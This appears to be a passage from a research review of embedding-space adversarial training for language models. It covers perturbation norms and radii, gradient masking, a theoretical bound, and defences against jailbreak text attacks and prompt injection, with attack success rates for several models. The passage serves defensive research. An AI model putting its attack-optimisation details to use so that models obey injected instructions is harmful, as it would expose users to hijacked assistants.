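Each token has its own ball, so the threat norm is L2 within a token and L-infinity across tokens. Taking a normalised-gradient step for each token gives the steepest step under this mixed norm. If two tokens have gradients of length 5 and 0.5 and the step size is 0.1, both move by 0.1 and the linear gain is 0.55. A single L2 step over both tokens, with the same total length of 0.14, would gain 0.71 but move the second token by only 0.014. Per-token steps therefore spread the attack over the whole text, much as a sign step spreads it over a whole image.

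The training loss is a weighted average of the clean and adversarial losses. Elimadi varied the radius and the weight on the adversarial part. The table shows how much ten attack steps raised the loss on new text, and the gap between the losses under one-step and ten-step attacks:

| Radius | Adversarial weight | Rise in loss | Gap between attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 1.642 | 0.907 |
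| 5% | 0.2 | 0.655 | 0.153 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.494 | 0.087 |
| 7.5% | 0.2 | 0.556 | 0.104 |
| 7.5% | 0.5 | 0.413 | 0.057 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.495 | 0.079 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.362 | 0.041 |

A larger radius and a larger weight both help, and they partly substitute for each other. Raising the radius from 5% to 10% at a weight of 0.2 gives almost the same result as raising the weight to 0.5 at a radius of 5%. Elimadi treated a gap above 0.10 as a possible sign of gradient masking and ruled out two of the six adversarially trained models on that basis.

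The most robust model still chose the right name 99.4% of the time in sentences where one of two people gives something to the other. It did worse than the model trained without attacks at completing a range of years with a later year, scoring 0.442 against 0.671. This score is the probability the model gives to later years minus the probability it gives to earlier ones.

One-step training also collapsed here, in an earlier attempt to train from scratch. The model ended with a loss of 1.20 under the one-step attack used in training and 24.70 under ten-step PGD. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give a loss of 10.8. The 1.20 is also suspiciously low, since models of this size usually have a loss of around 3 on unaltered web text. Label leaking is a likely explanation, with the correct next token as the label. The ten-step runs stayed stable, but they began from a pretrained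 model, so the number of steps may not be the only reason.

### Why the radius scales with the embeddings

Pixel values have a fixed range, but a network can change the scale of its embeddings during training. Suppose the average embedding has length 4 and the attack radius is fixed at 0.4. If the network doubles every embedding and halves the weights applied to them, its outputs stay the same, but the attack can now change an embedding by at most 5% of its length instead of 10%. The network would appear more robust only because its embeddings are larger.

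Miyato and colleagues called this a "pathological solution" and prevented it by normalising the embeddings to a fixed mean and variance. Elimadi's relative radius has a similar effect, since doubling the embeddings also doubles the radius. However, the radius scales with the average embedding length, so tokens with short embeddings change proportionally more.

Some work still uses fixed radii for later layers. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) perturbs activations at four depths in three different language models, always with eight steps, an L2 radius of 2.0 and a learning rate of 0.001. Unless the activations have the same norm everywhere, a radius of 2.0 allows a different relative change at each depth and in each model. The steps may also be too short to reach the radius. If the attack moves each activation by about 0.001 per step, as the Adam optimiser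 does at this learning rate, a token with 4,096 activations can move an L2 distance of at most about 0.51 in eight steps. A radius of 2.0 per token would then never limit an attack that starts from a perturbation of zero.

### Norms and budgets for small datasets

Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an older language model often used for classification, on 1,000 messages from Banking77, a set of bank customers' questions in 77 classes. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Each training example came from a single attack step on the embeddings. These are the accuracies for three norms and seven budgets:

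| Budget ε | L-infinity | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3% | 9.4% | 65.6% |
| 1 | 2.8% | 70.2% | 67.2% |
| 0.1 | 2.8% | 70.2% | 68.1% |
| 0.01 | 4.4% | 68.3% | 67.8% |
| 0.001 | 63.0% | 67.8% | 67.1% |
| 0.0001 | 72.9% | 66.9% | 67.0% |
| 0.00001 | 67.4% | 67.4% | 67.6% |

Without adversarial training, accuracy was 66.4%. Cohen and colleagues chose the L-infinity norm with ε = 0.0001, the best setting in the table. The useful range of ε is narrow. Accuracy drops below 66.4% when ε is ten times larger, and is not far above the 1.3% expected from guessing when ε is a hundred times larger.

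The same ε produces very different perturbations in the three columns. As Cohen and colleagues write the algorithms, each step applies to a whole batch of 32 messages. With 20 tokens per message and 768 numbers per token, a sign step of 0.0001 has an L2 length of about 0.07. The closest L2 setting is 0.1, which scored 2.7 points lower than the sign step. The L1 step changes only one number in the entire batch, which likely explains why its accuracy hardly depends on ε.

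This is modest evidence for L-infinity, because the standard deviations are about 1 point for both matched settings and choosing the best of 21 settings tends to overstate its performance. Cohen and colleagues also found that typos and word changes shift many embedding values by small, similar amounts, which fits an L-infinity budget better than a sparse one.

The accuracies in the table appear to be for unaltered messages, and the method's main benefit may be better learning from little data. With LoRA and a newer model, DeBERTa, adversarial training added 23.6 points on unaltered messages and 17 to 19 points on messages with replaced, deleted or swapped words. When all the weights were trainable, it added only about 1 point on either kind of message.

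Cohen and colleagues also tried perturbing later layers of BERT, and accuracy fell to between 6% and 7%, compared with 57.6% when they perturbed the embeddings in the same experiment. They think perturbing later layers destroys meaning in ways that no real sentence could. But latent adversarial training has worked on later layers of other models, and a budget of 0.0001 should be negligible next to BERT's activations, which are typically of order one. If they used that budget for the later layers too, something else probably went wrong.

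### A theory linking embeddings to text

Embedding perturbations produce vectors that match no token, so it isn't obvious why training on them should protect against altered text. Fu and Wang study this question in a simplified model. A prompt contains N examples, each an input and its output under a linear rule, followed by a new input. An embedding matrix W transforms the inputs, and a linear transformer then has to infer the rule from the examples and predict the output for the new input.

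During training, an attacker changes each example's embedding by up to ε in L2. At test time, the attacker instead changes the raw inputs of the last M examples, each by up to ρ, which stands in for adding an adversarial ending to a prompt. Fu and Wang replace the training loss with an upper bound that they can solve exactly. They then prove that the worst-case test error is at most

$$O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+O(1)$$

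The σᵢ are the singular values of W, which measure how strongly it stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. The bound falls as ε grows, so a larger radius in embedding space gives a better guarantee against changes to the raw input.

The guarantee is an upper bound, so the actual error need not fall when the bound does. For a fixed W, the predictions in Fu and Wang's formula for the trained network also shrink towards zero as ε grows. A network that always outputs zero is perfectly stable but useless, and its error fits within the bound's constant O(1) term. With ε = 0.05, ε⁴ is about 0.000006, so the radius makes a noticeable difference only if σ_min is also around 0.05 or smaller.

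The simplified model also contains the scaling loophole. Doubling W and dividing the attention weights by four leaves every prediction unchanged but quarters the perturbation penalty in Fu and Wang's training objective. Training can therefore cancel the effect of a fixed radius by enlarging the embeddings, and the bound doesn't rule this out because it takes the final W as given.

The bound is smallest when no singular value is very large or very small. Fu and Wang therefore add a penalty to continuous adversarial training:

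$$\beta\sum_i(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma)^2$$

Here σ̄ is the average singular value of the model's embedding matrix. The penalty also discourages enlarging the embeddings, because scaling up the matrix spreads its singular values further apart.

They tested the penalty on six chatbots with six text attacks, always training with ε = 0.05. The table shows the average success rate of the attacks, followed by the model's win rate against an older reference model on ordinary questions. A good defence has a low attack success rate and a high win rate.

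| Model | Original | Continuous training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 60.1% / 76.9% | 7.6% / 36.7% | 10.9% / 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% / 91.0% | 4.9% / 15.8% | 5.8% / 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 21.2% / 86.7% | 12.4% / 67.5% | 5.7% / 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5% / 86.0% | 2.1% / 45.7% | 2.5% / 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8% / 91.1% | 12.5% / 77.1% | 9.0% / 74.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 21.7% / 64.0% | 6.1% / 41.8% | 6.3% / 40.4% |

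Training on embedding perturbations also protects models against text attacks. Part of this protection may come from damage to the model, since a model that answers badly is harder to misuse, and Mistral's win rate fell from 91% to 16%.

The penalty kept Vicuna and Mistral more useful and made Llama-2 and Qwen more robust, but on Llama-3.1 it lowered the win rate by 16 points without making attacks less successful. Fu and Wang reduced the weight on the harmful requests from 0.5 to 0.1 when they added the penalty, and the lower weight alone could explain why some models stayed more useful. A run with the lower weight and no penalty would be more informative than varying β between 0.2 and 1, which showed no clear trend.

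None of these tests varies the radius, so they don't check the theory's main prediction. Elimadi did vary it, but measured robustness to embedding attacks rather than altered text.

### When fixed text attacks worked better

Chen and colleagues studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as an email or a web page. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to prefer answers that follow the user over answers that follow the hidden instruction. The baseline used simple injected instructions written in advance. In six other runs, they also attacked the model by inserting ten trainable embeddings into or after each injected instruction and optimising them to make the model obey it.

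The table gives the success rate of a fixed set of text injections and the accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Before training, these were 98.1% and 46.5%.

| Training attack | Steps | Injection success | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed text only | – | 1.8% | 46.7% |
| Embeddings at random positions | 5 | 7.0% | 45.3% |
| Embeddings at random positions | 10 | 4.4% | 40.4% |
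| Embeddings between sentences | 5 | 3.3% | 45.2% |
| Embeddings between sentences | 10 | 2.2% | 25.9% |
| Embeddings at the end | 5 | 4.4% | 46.7% |
| Embeddings at the end | 10 | 2.2% | 38.9% |

All six versions were less secure than the baseline. Ten steps gave more security than five in every position but always reduced MMLU-Pro accuracy, in one case by 19 points.

### Step settings or the gap between vectors and words

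The attack's settings may explain some of this. The AdamW optimiser, with a learning rate of 0.0005, moves each number by about that much per step, and Chen and colleagues describe no limit on the total change. An embedding with 4,096 numbers can therefore move up to 0.16 in L2 after five steps and 0.32 after ten. Fu and Wang's radius for a Llama model of the same size was 0.05, so the perturbations were probably large enough and may have been too large, which would fit the loss of general ability. Going from five steps to ten also doubled the maximum perturbation, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a better search from that of a larger perturbation. Ten shorter steps within a radius set relative to the embeddings would be a useful test.

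The other explanation is that the perturbed embeddings don't resemble anything a text attacker can produce. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measured the L-infinity distance from each token's embedding to its nearest neighbour in BERT-tiny, a very small version of BERT. The median was 0.106 and the minimum 0.030, while the paper's perturbation radii were 0.001 to 0.002. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) mapped perturbed embeddings back to the most similar token and recovered the original words. Replacing a word moves its embedding far outside the small region around the text that typical embedding attacks explore.

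Cohen and colleagues provide a direct test of this gap. On a task that classifies the relationship between two words, deleting a character cut accuracy from 89.8% to 60.7%. Training on embedding perturbations raised the latter figure only to 60.8%. They then used the gradient to choose among real misspellings, taking the one with the largest value of

$$g\cdot\bigl(E(z)-E(x)\bigr)$$

where g is the gradient at the original text x, and z is a version with one character edited. This is the same linear estimate of the gain that underlies FGSM, applied to a finite list of texts. Using these misspellings for part of each batch raised accuracy to 65.1%.

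Other methods also combine embedding perturbations with changes to the text. MixAT adds some text attacks to the embedding perturbations, and *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as about as fast as purely continuous training. *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* (Sajad, 2025) pairs a one-step embedding attack with random typos.

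The gap can't fully explain Chen and colleagues' result, because continuous training did protect Fu and Wang's chatbots against text attacks. One difference is that Chen and colleagues inserted new vectors instead of slightly changing existing ones. If every injected instruction in training comes with ten vectors that match no word, the model can learn to detect injected instructions by those vectors and rely less on the instruction itself. That would be another case of a network recognising the training attack instead of resisting it, although Chen and colleagues did not test for this.

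The comparison also favours the baseline, which was both trained and tested on fixed text attacks. It failed 85% to 95% of the time against attackers who kept refining their injections. Chen and colleagues don't report how the six embedding-trained models did against such attackers. They did train a model with the same loss on text injections found by a search of 240 attempts per example, and refined attacks succeeded against it 24% to 32% of the time. Changing the training loss as well reduced that to between 7% and 12%.
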